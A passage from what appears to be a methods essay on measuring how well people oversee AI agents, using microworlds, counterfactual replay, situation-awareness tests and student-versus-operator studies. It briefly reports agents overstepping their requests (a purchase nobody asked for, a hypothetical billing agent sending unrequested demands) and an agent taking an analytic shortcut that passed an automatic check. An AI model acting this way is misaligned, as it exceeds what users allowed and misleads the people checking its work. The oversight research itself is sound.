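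In a microworld, a researcher can measure how much the human's intervention helped by restoring the initial state, repeating the same weather and fires, and letting the agent work alone. A company could hardly do the same with a deployed agent, for example by letting it delete a customer database to measure how much the person who stopped it had saved.

The two runs should differ only in whether a person makes the decisions. If the agent normally waits for approval, for example, a program should approve automatically after a similar delay. Otherwise, the unsupervised agent might do better only because it was faster. A language model might also behave differently if its instructions mention a supervisor, so the instructions should be the same in both runs.

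One unsupervised run is enough if the agent and the simulation always behave identically, but a language model may choose differently each time. Suppose an agent working alone loses 12, 0, 0, 15 and 3 houses in five runs. The average is 6, but the standard error, a measure of how far such an average tends to be from the true one, is about 3. If the agent loses two houses with an overseer, the apparent benefit of four houses is very uncertain. With 50 unsupervised runs and similar variation, the standard error would be about 1. These extra runs are easy to add because they need no participants.

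Peh and colleagues use unsupervised runs in a similar way to design tests for people who work with AI. They first measure how often a task can be passed with strategies that take little effort and no skill, such as handing in the AI's answer unchanged, and call the best strategy's success rate the AI floor. If the floor is 50 percent, a task of medium difficulty for the person yields only a third as much information about their skill as it would with a floor of zero. Even if the AI fails all of five runs, its true success rate could be as high as 45 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the floor is below 10 percent takes 29 failures in a row.

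In a study of oversight, strategies that require no judgment include approving everything and blocking everything. In the worked example, blocking everything scores slightly better, by 40 points, so an overseer has to beat approving everything by more than that to show skill. With an agent that causes more harm, the gap would be larger, and an overseer who blocked everything without thinking could have a net benefit high enough to look skilled. Researchers should therefore report the results of both strategies beside the participants' scores.

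### The quality and timing of interventions

An overseer may detect a failure but be unable to do anything about it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Measuring the timing of an intervention requires two numbers. The delay is the time between the first visible evidence of a failure and the intervention. The margin is the time between the intervention and the last moment when it could have prevented the damage. In the earlier forest example, the misdirected trucks first appeared on the screen in minute three, and minute six was the last chance to save the village. An overseer who steps in at minute five has a delay of two minutes and a margin of one. One who steps in at minute seven has a delay of four minutes and a margin of minus one.

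The average delay before overseers intervene can be misleading because it leaves out those who never do. Suppose nine out of ten overseers catch a failure using one screen, taking three minutes on average, while four out of ten catch it using another, taking two minutes. The second screen has the shorter average only because the slower overseers never intervened. A better measure is the share of all overseers who intervene before it is too late to help.

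To judge the quality of an intervention, a researcher can return the simulation to the moment just before it and let the agent continue:

value = loss without the intervention − loss with it

Two overseers who notice the same failure both get full marks for detection, even if their interventions differ in value. Suppose the first moves a truck from the north to the village, which saves ten houses there but lets three burn in the north. That intervention is worth seven houses. If the second moves a truck with no water, no houses are saved in the village and the three in the north still burn, so the intervention is worth minus three.

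*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses counterfactual replay of this kind to test AI supervisors that watch an agent do simulated office work. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor can allow the action or replace it, but it can intervene only once per run. Letting a mistake through counts against the supervisor, as does disrupting a run that would have succeeded. Researchers could give a human overseer the same choices, but with only one intervention allowed, they would miss much of what happens in a longer run, including how people recover from their own bad corrections.

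A single replay can make a sensible intervention look bad. Suppose an overseer stops an agent from using an old wind report. When the researcher replays that moment without the intervention, the agent may succeed because the wind happens to turn back. The intervention would then look useless or harmful, even though it was a good decision given what the overseer could know. Replaying the same moment many times with different weather and averaging the results greatly reduces the effect of luck.

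### What the overseer understood

Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the system, what it means and where it is heading. In the standard test, researchers freeze the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hide the screen and ask the participant questions about these three parts, then let the participant continue the task. The score is the share of correct answers, preferably reported separately for each part.

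In the forest fire simulation, the researcher might ask the human where the two trucks are, why the village is in more danger than it was a minute ago, and which houses will be burning in three minutes if nobody changes the agent's orders. The researcher can check the first answer against the program's data and the third by running a copy of the simulation three minutes ahead. This is a big advantage over a real fire, where an expert would have to estimate which houses would burn.

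Researchers also need to ask overseers about the agent, such as what it is trying to do and which information it is using. These questions are harder to write because they can reveal the failure. An overseer asked how old the agent's wind report is will probably check the report as soon as the screen returns. Researchers can hide such a question among others about things that are working properly, or freeze the simulation for only half of the participants and see whether that half catches more failures than the other.

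Good situation awareness is only weak evidence of good performance. A meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the two, with individual results plausibly ranging from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, calls the relationship moderate. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* lists six problems with freezing the task and considers eye movements as an alternative. Tracking eye movements doesn't require an interruption, but it mainly shows where people looked, and an overseer can look straight at a wind report without noticing its date.

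Researchers can also test what people know about a system before they run it. In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018), 137 Berlin high-school students drew arrows between the Tailorshop's variables to show which affected which, judged rules of thumb and chose the best decision for a given state of the factory. Their knowledge of how the factory worked correlated at 0.43 with their later performance. These tests and general knowledge of economics together accounted for 34 percent of the differences in performance. An oversight study would need a similar test about the agent, for example one in which people pick which of six situations the agent is likely to handle badly.

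Another kind of test comes after people hand in their work. Peh and colleagues turn the AI off and ask them what the work says or does. An answer counts as correct if it accurately describes the work, even if the work is wrong. The test separates people who knowingly accepted something bad from those who didn't know what they had accepted. It can also show that someone doesn't understand the good work they handed in. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

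Feeling in control differs from all of these, and Dissanayake and colleagues likewise distinguish between perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured the gap by asking 80 students to sort faulty products from intact ones, first alone and then with an automated aid. Half of the students had an aid that was significantly better than they were at telling the products apart (d′ = 2.6), yet they trusted it only about as much as they trusted their own unaided decisions. Telling people after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid and improved their results with it, but it did not stop people with an inferior aid from following it too often.

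Self-confidence had no effect on how much the students relied on the aid, contrary to Lee and Moray's account of why people take over from automation. Ratings of control are still worth collecting, because an overseer who feels safe may stop checking, but they cannot replace a measure of detection.

### Whether the scores are reliable

A score is reliable to the extent that differences between people's scores reflect lasting differences in how well they do the task. Danner and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.70 for a single month of the Tailorshop's trend score and 0.96 for the sum over 11 months, where 1 means no random error. They could not estimate the reliability of the monthly changes in value, because their statistical model did not fit the data.

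The figure of 0.96 is better evidence of consistency within one run than of how the same person would do if they started again, because a company that gets into trouble in month four may go on losing money in months five and six. Süß and Kretzschmar used a more demanding test. Their students ran two versions of the factory with different starting conditions, and the two results had a correlation of 0.67.

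The standard formula for combining repeated measurements shows how many runs a more reliable score would need:

reliability of k runs = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.67, combining two runs gives a reliability of 0.80, and it takes five runs to exceed 0.90. Each run lasted about 50 minutes, so assessing one person that reliably would take more than four hours. Süß and Kretzschmar also recommend combining several runs, citing a 2002 study by Rigas, Carling and Brehmer on the reliability and validity of microworld scores.

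Scores can be less reliable when an experiment compares groups than when an employer assesses one person. Random error makes a difference between two screens harder to detect, but it does not favour either screen, and a study can compensate by adding participants. At a reliability of 0.67, it needs about 50% more participants than it would with a perfectly reliable score. An employer who wants to know whether a particular person can oversee an agent can only test that person more.

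A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. In the study by Danner and colleagues, the trend score had a correlation of 0.31 with both an intelligence test and success in a simulated space flight, another dynamic task. Its correlation with supervisors' ratings of people's work was 0.19, and this link remained after the researchers adjusted for intelligence. The trend score was unrelated to income. Men had more profitable months than women (3.6 against 2.3), but they did not differ significantly in the space flight or the intelligence test. Part of the score therefore seems to reflect something specific to the shirt factory.

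Intelligence matters more to performance in microworlds than Dörner's group believed after its work with Lohhausen. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and problem-solving performance. According to Süß and Kretzschmar, the correlation was 0.58 for very small artificial systems and 0.34 for realistic microworlds. They attribute the difference partly to the more reliable scores from small systems and partly to people's use of what they already know in realistic ones. Unreliable scores may also help explain why some early studies found no relationship, since a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.41 if the microworld score had a reliability of 0.67.

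Personality and motivation seem to predict performance less well than reasoning ability and relevant knowledge do. Birney, Beckmann and colleagues (2018) examined 16 non-cognitive factors in *Moderators of learning and performance trajectories in microworld simulations* and found that only three, all concerning people's mindset, helped to predict performance beyond reasoning ability. An experimenter who compares two groups of overseers should therefore measure reasoning and relevant knowledge beforehand, or at least assign people to groups at random.

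All of these figures come from people who controlled the system themselves. Overseers' scores may be less reliable, because an overseer has something to do mainly when the agent fails, and a run may contain only one or two failures. A live agent also makes different mistakes with each participant, which adds random variation. Peh and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found no validated test of an individual's full set of skills for controlling AI agents. An oversight study could take a first step towards one by giving each participant two comparable runs with different seeded failures and reporting how closely their hit rates, delays and net benefits agree between the two runs.

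## What novice participants can and cannot show

Testing whether a new screen helps people catch an agent's first failure may require about 90 people for each version of the screen, or 180 to compare two versions. Hardly anyone can recruit 180 licensed reactor operators, because they are few and busy and their training simulators are in constant use. Most microworld experiments have therefore relied on students, whom a university can supply in those numbers, or, more recently, on people recruited and paid online.

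Novices also start with roughly equal knowledge, whereas experienced people bring habits from their own workplaces. A red light means that a valve is open in American commercial nuclear plants but closed in naval reactors, so a former naval operator might misread a simulated panel that a student could read correctly after an hour of training.

Some kinds of findings from novices are more likely than others to apply to experts. Suppose that showing the age of the wind report raises the share of students who catch an agent's mistake from 40 to 60 percent. Among experienced fire commanders, the same change might raise it from 80 to 85 percent. The change would help both groups, but by different amounts, and with the new screen 40 percent of students and 15 percent of commanders would still miss the mistake. The groups might also catch it in different ways, with students checking the age of the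 report and commanders noticing that the smoke isn't blowing the way the report says. A designer choosing between two screens mainly needs to know which one works better, but a company deciding whether one overseer is enough to make an agent safe needs the absolute failure rate, which is much harder to learn from students.

### The Human Performance Test Facility

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews the design of control rooms, set up a research programme called the Human Performance Test Facility partly to find out whether students could stand in for operators. The commission bought two copies of a simulator of a generic nuclear plant in 2012 and placed one at the University of Central Florida. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes the first three experiments. The guiding principle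 was "equal but different", meaning the students' screens and tasks would be simpler than an operator's but make the same mental demands.

The researchers cut one control panel from 197 instruments and controls to 113 and shortened the labels. They also disconnected the model of the reactor's physics, because a plant that responded to each participant would have given everyone a different experience. A researcher played the senior operator and read out instructions, while an actor posed as a second participant.

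The students did three kinds of task. In checking, they found an instrument and confirmed its state. In detection, they watched a gauge for five minutes and clicked whenever it changed, which happened 60 times. In response implementation, they opened or shut a valve. The researchers did not ask them to diagnose faults in the plant or decide how to respond, because students lacked the knowledge for either.

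The first two experiments had 152 students, who used either a desktop computer with a mouse or a wall of touchscreens. The third had 18 Commission employees who had operated commercial or naval reactors. They used touchscreens with the original labels and the full number of controls.

Both groups found detection the most demanding task. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the former operators gave it an average of 37.6, against 23.7 for checking and 25.0 for operating valves. Other measures agreed less well. When asked to rate their workload mid-task, students gave the highest ratings during checking, while the operators' ratings did not differ significantly between tasks. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which reviews the three experiments, concludes that students can stand in for experts to help identify workload-related safety concerns.

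That conclusion is reasonable if it means that students can show which of several simple tasks is the most tiring, but it is less convincing as a claim about how much workload a task causes. The operators had a more complicated panel than the students, so similar ratings could mean that the operators' experience offset the extra complexity. Ratings also differed between the two roles in each pair of operators. The nine operators in one role gave an average rating of 37.9, while the nine in the other gave 19.6. This gap was larger than any difference between the tasks, so how closely the students resembled the operators depends partly on which operators they are compared with.

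Similar workload is also weak evidence that two groups make similar numbers of mistakes. The students who used touchscreens reported less workload than those who used a mouse, but they performed worse. They responded correctly to 48 percent of gauge changes, against 65 percent with the mouse, and 28 percent of their valve operations were correct, against 60 percent. Researchers who had measured only workload would have recommended the worse interface. Students and experts could likewise report equal workload while one group made far more mistakes.

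The experiments are also less useful for research on oversight because they left out parts of the job. The physics model was disconnected, so nothing participants did affected what happened later, and the task was not a microworld in the sense used here. Watching a gauge resembles watching an agent for an obvious lapse. But an overseer also has to judge whether an agent's orders make sense and decide what to do if they don't, and the experiments excluded both activities.

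Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, later put former operators in both a digital simulator and a full-scope one. They concluded that results from digital simulators apply to older analogue control rooms only under certain conditions. The study tests whether a digital simulator can substitute for a full-scope one, but not whether novices can substitute for operators.

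### Students and operators in the same microworld

Rancor, a microworld that Idaho National Laboratory developed with the University of Idaho, allows a more direct comparison. It runs on a laptop and simulates a simplified reactor that responds to the participant's actions. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 operators from South Korean plants with 20 nuclear engineering students. Everyone used the same simulator and paper procedures. Each person completed three routine scenarios, such as starting up the reactor, and three with a fault, such as a failed pump.

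The students made nine errors per thousand tasks and the operators six. Overall speed did not differ significantly, at 5.1 seconds per task for students and 4.8 for operators. However, operators were slower than students in the routine scenarios (6.2 seconds against 5.6), and the published averages imply that they were faster when something had gone wrong (3.4 against 4.7). An experiment with only routine scenarios would have made experience appear to slow people down.

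During routine operation, the operators looked mainly at the core temperature, while the students also kept looking at the control rods and the power controls. Park and colleagues suggest that the operators knew which information they needed and that the students were still searching the screen for options.

Self-reported workload was a useful warning sign of errors only for the students. Its correlation with error rate was 0.49 for students, but 0.17 and not statistically significant for operators. Operators made few errors, so there was less variation to explain. A system that called for help whenever an overseer reported high workload might therefore look promising in a student experiment but do little for professionals.

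The difference in error rates was only just statistically significant. The significance levels of the correlations suggest that the researchers treated the 240 runs as if each came from a different person, when they came from 40 people. If they compared error rates in the same way, the evidence that operators made fewer errors is weaker than the published figure implies.

*An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects When Using a Simplified Nuclear Simulator* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023) then examined whether practice would close the gap. Sixteen students from the same department used Rancor in four sessions about two weeks apart, with four scenarios in each. The table compares them with the participants in the earlier study.

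| Group | Study | Errors per 1,000 tasks | Seconds per task | Self-rated situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, six runs | Park and colleagues | 9.0 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| Students, first of four sessions | Yang and colleagues | 23.6 | 9.2 | 28.9 |
| Students, last of four sessions | Yang and colleagues | 6.7 | 6.5 | 33.6 |
| Operators, six runs | Park and colleagues | 6.0 | 4.8 | 20.2 |

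By the last session, the students made almost as few errors as the operators but still took about a third longer on each task. Yang and colleagues conclude that the students' accuracy had become similar to the operators'. The averages support this, but the statistical test adds little, because it also found no significant difference in the second session, when the students made 12.5 errors per thousand tasks, about twice the operators' rate.

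Self-rated awareness is even less useful for comparing the groups. From the start, the students rated their understanding of the situation well above how the operators rated theirs, and Yang and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason. A student who doesn't know what there is to notice may honestly report noticing everything. Freezing the simulation and asking questions with known answers would avoid this problem.

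The two groups of students also differed greatly from each other, even though they came from the same department and used the same simulator. One made 9 errors per thousand tasks, and the other made 23.6 in its first session. This matters because Idaho National Laboratory hopes to use data from students and simple simulators to estimate how professionals would perform in a full-scope simulator. The simplest correction would multiply the students' error rate by the ratio of operators' errors to students' errors. That ratio is about two-thirds with the first group of students and about a quarter with the second. If students in a new experiment made 20 errors per thousand tasks, the estimate for operators would be about 13 using the first group's ratio and about 5 using the second's.

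### Where experience helps

Reactor operators follow written procedures, which may narrow the gap between them and students. Running a company leaves more room for judgement. *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Devore Edelstein and colleagues, 2017) examined whether experience makes people more adaptable or more rigid. In the study, 140 business owners, business students and psychology students managed CHOCO FINE, a simulated chocolate company in Vienna with more than 1,000 variables.

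The business owners explored the situation in more detail at the beginning and adjusted their decisions more. Group membership accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how often people changed their staffing decisions, and for slightly more of the variation in changes to advertising. But the three groups did not differ significantly in average spending on advertising, market research or staff, so a researcher who looked only at the budgets would have missed most of what distinguished the owners.

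Only some expert habits were linked to better results. People who changed their staffing decisions more often tended to finish with more money (a correlation of 0.37), and this held after the researchers controlled for age, gender and the other decisions. The time people spent on the first two months was almost unrelated to the final result (0.05). There was therefore little sign that the owners' thorough start helped in the simulation, though it may still have been sensible, for instance if it prevented rare disasters.

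Güss and colleagues took the results as support for the view that experts are adaptable. The opposite danger is methodical rigidity, in which people repeat a learned sequence of actions although conditions have changed. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) lists it as one of 24 errors, but leaves open whether managers or students make such errors more often.

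Professionals make some of the same mistakes as students. Erling Moxnes gave 83 people, most of them professionals from the Norwegian fishing sector, control of a simulated fishery. Each had exclusive rights to the fish, which ruled out competition between fleets, the usual explanation for overfishing. They still built too many boats, with an average overcapacity of 60 percent, probably because they misjudged how slowly the fish stock responds. Players of the Beer Game similarly misjudge the beer already on its way. Students are probably a fairly good guide to the direction of experts' errors when those errors come from the structure of the system and not from ignorance of the trade.

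### Training, pay and other remedies

Researchers can try to make novices more like experts by training them to a set standard. In the Test Facility, students trained for about two hours and had to score at least 80 percent on tests of communication, navigation and the tasks themselves, with two attempts at each. Only four of 156 failed to complete the training, and average scores were above 95 percent. Yet the same students then got many of the valve operations wrong. The training ensured that they understood the procedures, but not that they would perform well afterwards.

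Such a standard creates an extra difficulty in a study of oversight, because trainees tested on whether they catch an agent's failures would see their first failure in that test rather than in the experiment. One solution is to test their knowledge of the task without the agent, for example by asking them where a fire will be in three minutes.

Repeated sessions reduce errors that come from unfamiliar controls. Güss, Tuason and Orduña (2015), in *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample*, had 103 students in the Philippines play the firefighting simulation WINFIRE twice. Their errors decreased and their successful strategies became more common. Some of the errors observers counted had little to do with judgement, such as sending a truck to a fire but forgetting to press the button that puts the fire out. Counting these in a first session would make novices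 look like worse decision makers than they are. But practice also teaches people the particular scenarios. The students who used Rancor completed 16 runs drawn from ten scenarios, so they must have repeated some, and part of their improvement may not carry over to a new fault.

Pay can make participants take the task more seriously, but a poor payment rule can reward carelessness. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 1,000 actions, a careful overseer who caught 15 of the 20 harmful ones would earn $9.46 at one cent per correct decision, while a careless one who approved everything would earn $9.80. If the researchers instead paid one cent for each unit of net benefit, the careful overseer would earn $14.02 and the careless one nothing. Even a good rule can only make participants try harder, without giving them knowledge they lack. It may also make them unrealistically attentive,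 since few employees receive a bonus for each mistake they catch in an agent's work.

Screening can distort the results in a similar way. Researchers who recruit online often exclude people who fail an attention check. Suppose that 70 of 100 participants are attentive and catch 60 percent of the agent's failures, while the other 30 catch 20 percent. The whole group catches 48 percent, but the screened group catches 60 percent. Screening helps researchers compare two interfaces because it reduces random variation, but an estimate of how often overseers fail then leaves out the people most likely to fail.

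A small group of experts can then check what a large group of novices has shown, as the 18 former operators did at the Test Facility. Such a group is too small to show how often experts fail. If seven of 18 missed a failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 64 percent. The group is more useful for confirming which of two screens works better, especially if each expert uses both. If 14 of the 18 did better with the new screen, a result at least that lopsided would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The experts should also do the same task as the novices, as they did in Rancor. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from the task rather than the people.

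### Who is an expert overseer?

All these comparisons assume that researchers know who the experts are. Reactor operators have licences, years of practice and a control room that may change little for decades. People who oversee AI agents usually have no comparable qualification, and many use an agent because they cannot do the work themselves.

An overseer needs to understand both the task and the agent, but may be an expert in only one. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Even knowledge of the task can be hard to define, because who counts as a novice depends on the error. An accountant who asks an agent for a billing program may be unable to read the code, yet know immediately that a member who has received a full refund should owe nothing. A programmer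 could fix the code quickly but might never think to test a refund.

Experience with an agent can also go out of date. Someone who has used an agent for a year may have learned to check its arithmetic and trust its searches. If a new version calculates perfectly but makes mistakes in its searches, this person could do worse than a beginner who checks both, for much the same reason that the naval operator misreads the red light. An experiment could test this by having half of the participants practise with the old version before everyone uses the new one.

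When a company sells an agent to the general public, many of the real overseers are beginners, so researchers want to know beginners' absolute failure rate. Students would still be a poor sample of those users if they were younger, more used to computers or less concerned about the result than someone whose own money is at stake. When an agent helps to run a power plant, students' failure rate is a poor guide to that of the real overseers, and researchers should expect students to show at most the direction of an effect.

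Researchers could cover both cases by recruiting some people who know the task and some who do not, then giving half of each group several weeks of practice with the agent. If a new screen helped all four groups, the designer could adopt it without deciding who counts as the expert. If it helped only people who knew the task, a company would have reason not to rely on it for customers who do not know it.

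## What ecological validity requires

Researchers who recruit the right overseers can still give them unrepresentative work to oversee. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people fixed one hidden defect and almost nobody fixed another. Recruiting more participants would not have shown which defect is more typical of coding agents' mistakes.

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, the psychologist Egon Brunswik (1956) observed that psychologists took care to test enough people but rarely tested enough situations. In one study of whether people can judge intelligence from appearance, 274 judges rated only 12 children. In another case, reported in a newspaper, a crowd had only two people to judge, a railway president and a criminal, and tried to tell which was which. He suspected that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people,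 because people are probably more alike than situations are.

Suppose the share of overseers who catch an error has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across errors. In a study that uses two errors, the choice of errors alone gives the average catch rate a standard error of about 18 points, regardless of how many people take part. With 20 errors, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

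### Cues and situations

Brunswik defined the "ecological validity" of a cue as its correlation with the thing it indicates, which is a narrower idea than realism. For example, people can't see distance directly, so they infer it from cues. Stanford Seidner compared features of magazine photographs with the real distances in the scenes. A point's distance had a correlation of about 0.6 with its height in the picture, 0.4 with the number of things in between, and 0.2 with brightness. Seidner had used only 12 pictures, and Brunswik expected the figures to change.

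Brunswik also asked how much people rely on each cue, which he called its utilisation. Someone who judges distance well should rely most on the cues with the highest validity. In oversight, if people ignore a cue that predicts an agent's failures well, training may help them. If they already rely most on the most valid cues and still miss failures, they need a screen with better cues.

Brunswik separately proposed representative design, in which researchers choose the situations in an experiment as a sample of those to which they want the findings to apply. To show how this might work, he had a researcher stop a student repeatedly during her ordinary day and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The researcher then measured it. Brunswik analysed 93 of the 174 situations and found that the student's estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99.

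That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and the student could occasionally be wrong by a factor of three or four without lowering the correlation much. Brunswik admitted that the study had taken an "almost inordinate amount of working time". *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a second way to achieve representative design, which is to construct situations that preserve the properties of the environment. Researchers who study an agent's rare failures will usually have to do this, because they can't wait for enough failures to happen.

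One property worth preserving in a microworld is how factors vary together in the real task. Experimenters often vary each factor independently so that they can tell which one had an effect. Brunswik objected that this separates factors that belong together. In a forest fire, for example, strong winds and late reports tend to occur together. When they are separated, experienced people gain nothing from habits that serve them well at work, as also happens when failures come at random moments. One experiment can't fully isolate each factor's effect while preserving how the factors vary together, but researchers can first vary them independently to find out which one matters, then test the result with the factors varying together again.

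### Why "realistic" settles little

Most psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the real setting. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers confused Brunswik's term with representative design and eventually with realism in general. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a 2026 review, found that 10 of the studies it covered (14.1 percent) still used "ecological" mainly to mean relevant to the real world.

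*Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* defends both meanings by arguing that the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. This is a sensible way to connect the two meanings, but a study and a job can differ in more than their cues. For example, an overseer may be given the same cues in both but have no time to look at them at work.

Holleman and colleagues object less to the new meaning than to how vaguely people use it. They cite a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike studied learning by putting hungry cats in boxes that opened if the cat pushed a latch, and a critic named Mills called the set-up unnatural. Thorndike replied that Mills had not said what in particular was wrong with it. Holleman and colleagues think that many present-day critics of laboratory work make the same mistake as Mills.

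Complexity is not a clearer standard. Vision researchers often use a blurry striped patch because a short formula describes it, but participants may find it stranger than a photograph of zebras. Moving a study out of the laboratory doesn't help either unless researchers specify the new setting. In one study of "real-world" interaction, people who baked a cake together seldom looked at each other. Holleman and colleagues suggest calling this cake-baking attention and comparing it with attention in waiting rooms or at shared meals. Hogarth, writing about economics, similarly argues that tests in abstract environments generalise only to "abstract realities".

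A study of coding agents might be called "realistic" because it has a real agent, real code, a deadline, or developers who will have to maintain the code. A study can have any of these features without the others. To judge whether its findings apply elsewhere, readers need to know which features it had and which ones affect whether people catch errors.

### Appearance, workings and mental demands

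A simulation can resemble a job in how it looks, how it works, or what the overseer has to notice, remember and decide. Students at the Human Performance Test Facility saw panels modelled on a real control room, but with no working plant behind them. C3Fire's grid, by contrast, looks little like a forest, but its fires respond to wind and vegetation.

Resemblance in mental demands is harder to recognise. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

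A forest fire simulation looks nothing like fly research but might test much the same skill. Suppose an agent applies the wind reading from one weather station to the whole forest on a day when the wind happens to be the same everywhere. The agent saves every house, and the overseer has to realise that the method was wrong although the result was right.

"Might" is necessary because resemblance of this kind is a matter of judgement. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, an overview of tests for people with schizophrenia, makes this point about the mental demands of tests. It also defines ecological validity as how well test results predict everyday behaviour, which researchers can check. A company could find out whether the developers who question the single weather station also catch shortcuts in their agents' code. They may not,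 since Größler and Strohhecker found that people's scores with a real funnel did not match their scores on similar problems on paper.

A simulation doesn't need to resemble the real task in every way. In a 2002 article on simulated task environments, Wayne Gray described simplified versions of complex tasks that keep the relationships a researcher wants to study and leave out others. What the researcher can leave out therefore depends on the research question. The table shows how this idea applies to oversight.

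| Question | What the simulation has to keep | What it can probably drop |
|---|---|---|
| Does showing the age of a report help overseers catch errors based on old data? | Old reports that look current, and too little time to check everything | The look of the real screen and most details of the job |
| Do overseers recover well after a late intervention? | Delays, permanent damage and an agent that responds to corrections | Realistic stories and technical vocabulary |
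| Can developers tell whether an agent's code is correct? | Real code and developers with the relevant knowledge | A situation that changes while they read, if they normally review finished work |
| How many failures will get past the overseers at one company? | The company's people, tasks, failures, cues and competing work | Only what researchers have shown to make no difference |

The last question is by far the most demanding, because it asks for an absolute failure rate and not a comparison.

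### What overseers do at work

Researchers have to know what the overseer's job involves before they can decide what a simulation should keep. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* is a useful start. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for it in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight, and experiments usually cover only two of them.

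| Activity | What developers described | What experiments usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Listing what the agent must never delete and maintaining a file of standing instructions | The researchers set the limits |
| Planning with the agent | Revising its plan, dividing the work into small pieces and sometimes writing the hardest piece of code themselves | The agent begins with a fixed goal |
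| Monitoring | Glancing at the agent's log, and seldom more | This is the main task in most microworlds |
| Later review | Reading the changes, running tests or comparing the answers of two agents | This is the main task in many studies of coding agents, but most microworlds end with the run |

There are exceptions, such as the live agent Magentic-UI, whose plan participants could edit. But microworlds mostly test the activity that these developers said they rarely did, and leave out much of the work that made that activity less necessary. An overseer who divides a job into five pieces may prevent more damage than one who watches the whole job attentively, but a standard microworld doesn't let the overseer divide the job.

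The mismatch may be smaller in other workplaces, since people who hand over longer jobs may monitor more. Dhanorkar and colleagues also asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the division into four activities partly reflects the questions. The developers described their own habits, which may differ from what an observer would have recorded.

Even the activities that experiments include can look different at work. When the developers reviewed an agent's work, several assumed that it had followed its plan, or that its code was correct if it passed its tests. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. When an agent went wrong halfway through, one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again, because correcting it rarely worked. An experiment that allows only small corrections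 would leave out this option.

In Passi and Singh's fieldwork, a scientist they call Ryo checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something is wrong with the data. But the plot can look plausible when the agent has shifted every label by one video frame, which happens if it confuses a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one. In Brunswik's terms, the plot is a highly valid cue for errors that disrupt the alternation but has almost no validity for the one-frame shift.

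These scientists were testing agents rather than relying on them for everyday research, so their work shows what experts can find when they look hard, but not how often they would look. The scientists also debated how much of the method to put in their requests. A sparse request exposed the agent's own assumptions, while a detailed one risked giving it the solution. Researchers who write the request for their participants make this choice themselves, and so partly determine which failures can occur.

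A microworld could easily include the missing activities. Before the fire starts, participants could require the agent to keep one truck near the village, then read and change its plan. Participants who set good limits will see fewer failures, so researchers could no longer compare all participants on the same failures. They could solve this by giving each participant's limits to a second person who only monitors the agent. If the second person does well with one set of limits and badly with another, the limits probably caused the difference.

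### Sampling from one deployment

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software, and researchers want to know how well the company's developers oversee the agent. The numbers in this example are invented.

The researchers start by listing the situations. In the company's records, 60 percent of the 2,000 tasks a month are small changes to old code, 25 percent are prototypes and 15 percent are long jobs that touch customers' accounts. A session with 20 tasks should therefore include about 12 small changes, 5 prototypes and 3 long jobs, drawn at random from the records. The researchers also need to know what else the developers are doing. They could message the developers at random moments, much as Brunswik's researcher stopped the student, and ask whether they are watching the agent, in a meeting or writing something else.

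Microworld designers can draw types of failure from documented incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. Designers can plant some of these directly in a microworld. In a boundary violation, for example, the agent does more than the user asked, as when OpenAI's Operator was asked to find cheap eggs and bought a dozen. In a microworld, a billing agent asked only to list overdue accounts might also send each customer a demand for payment.

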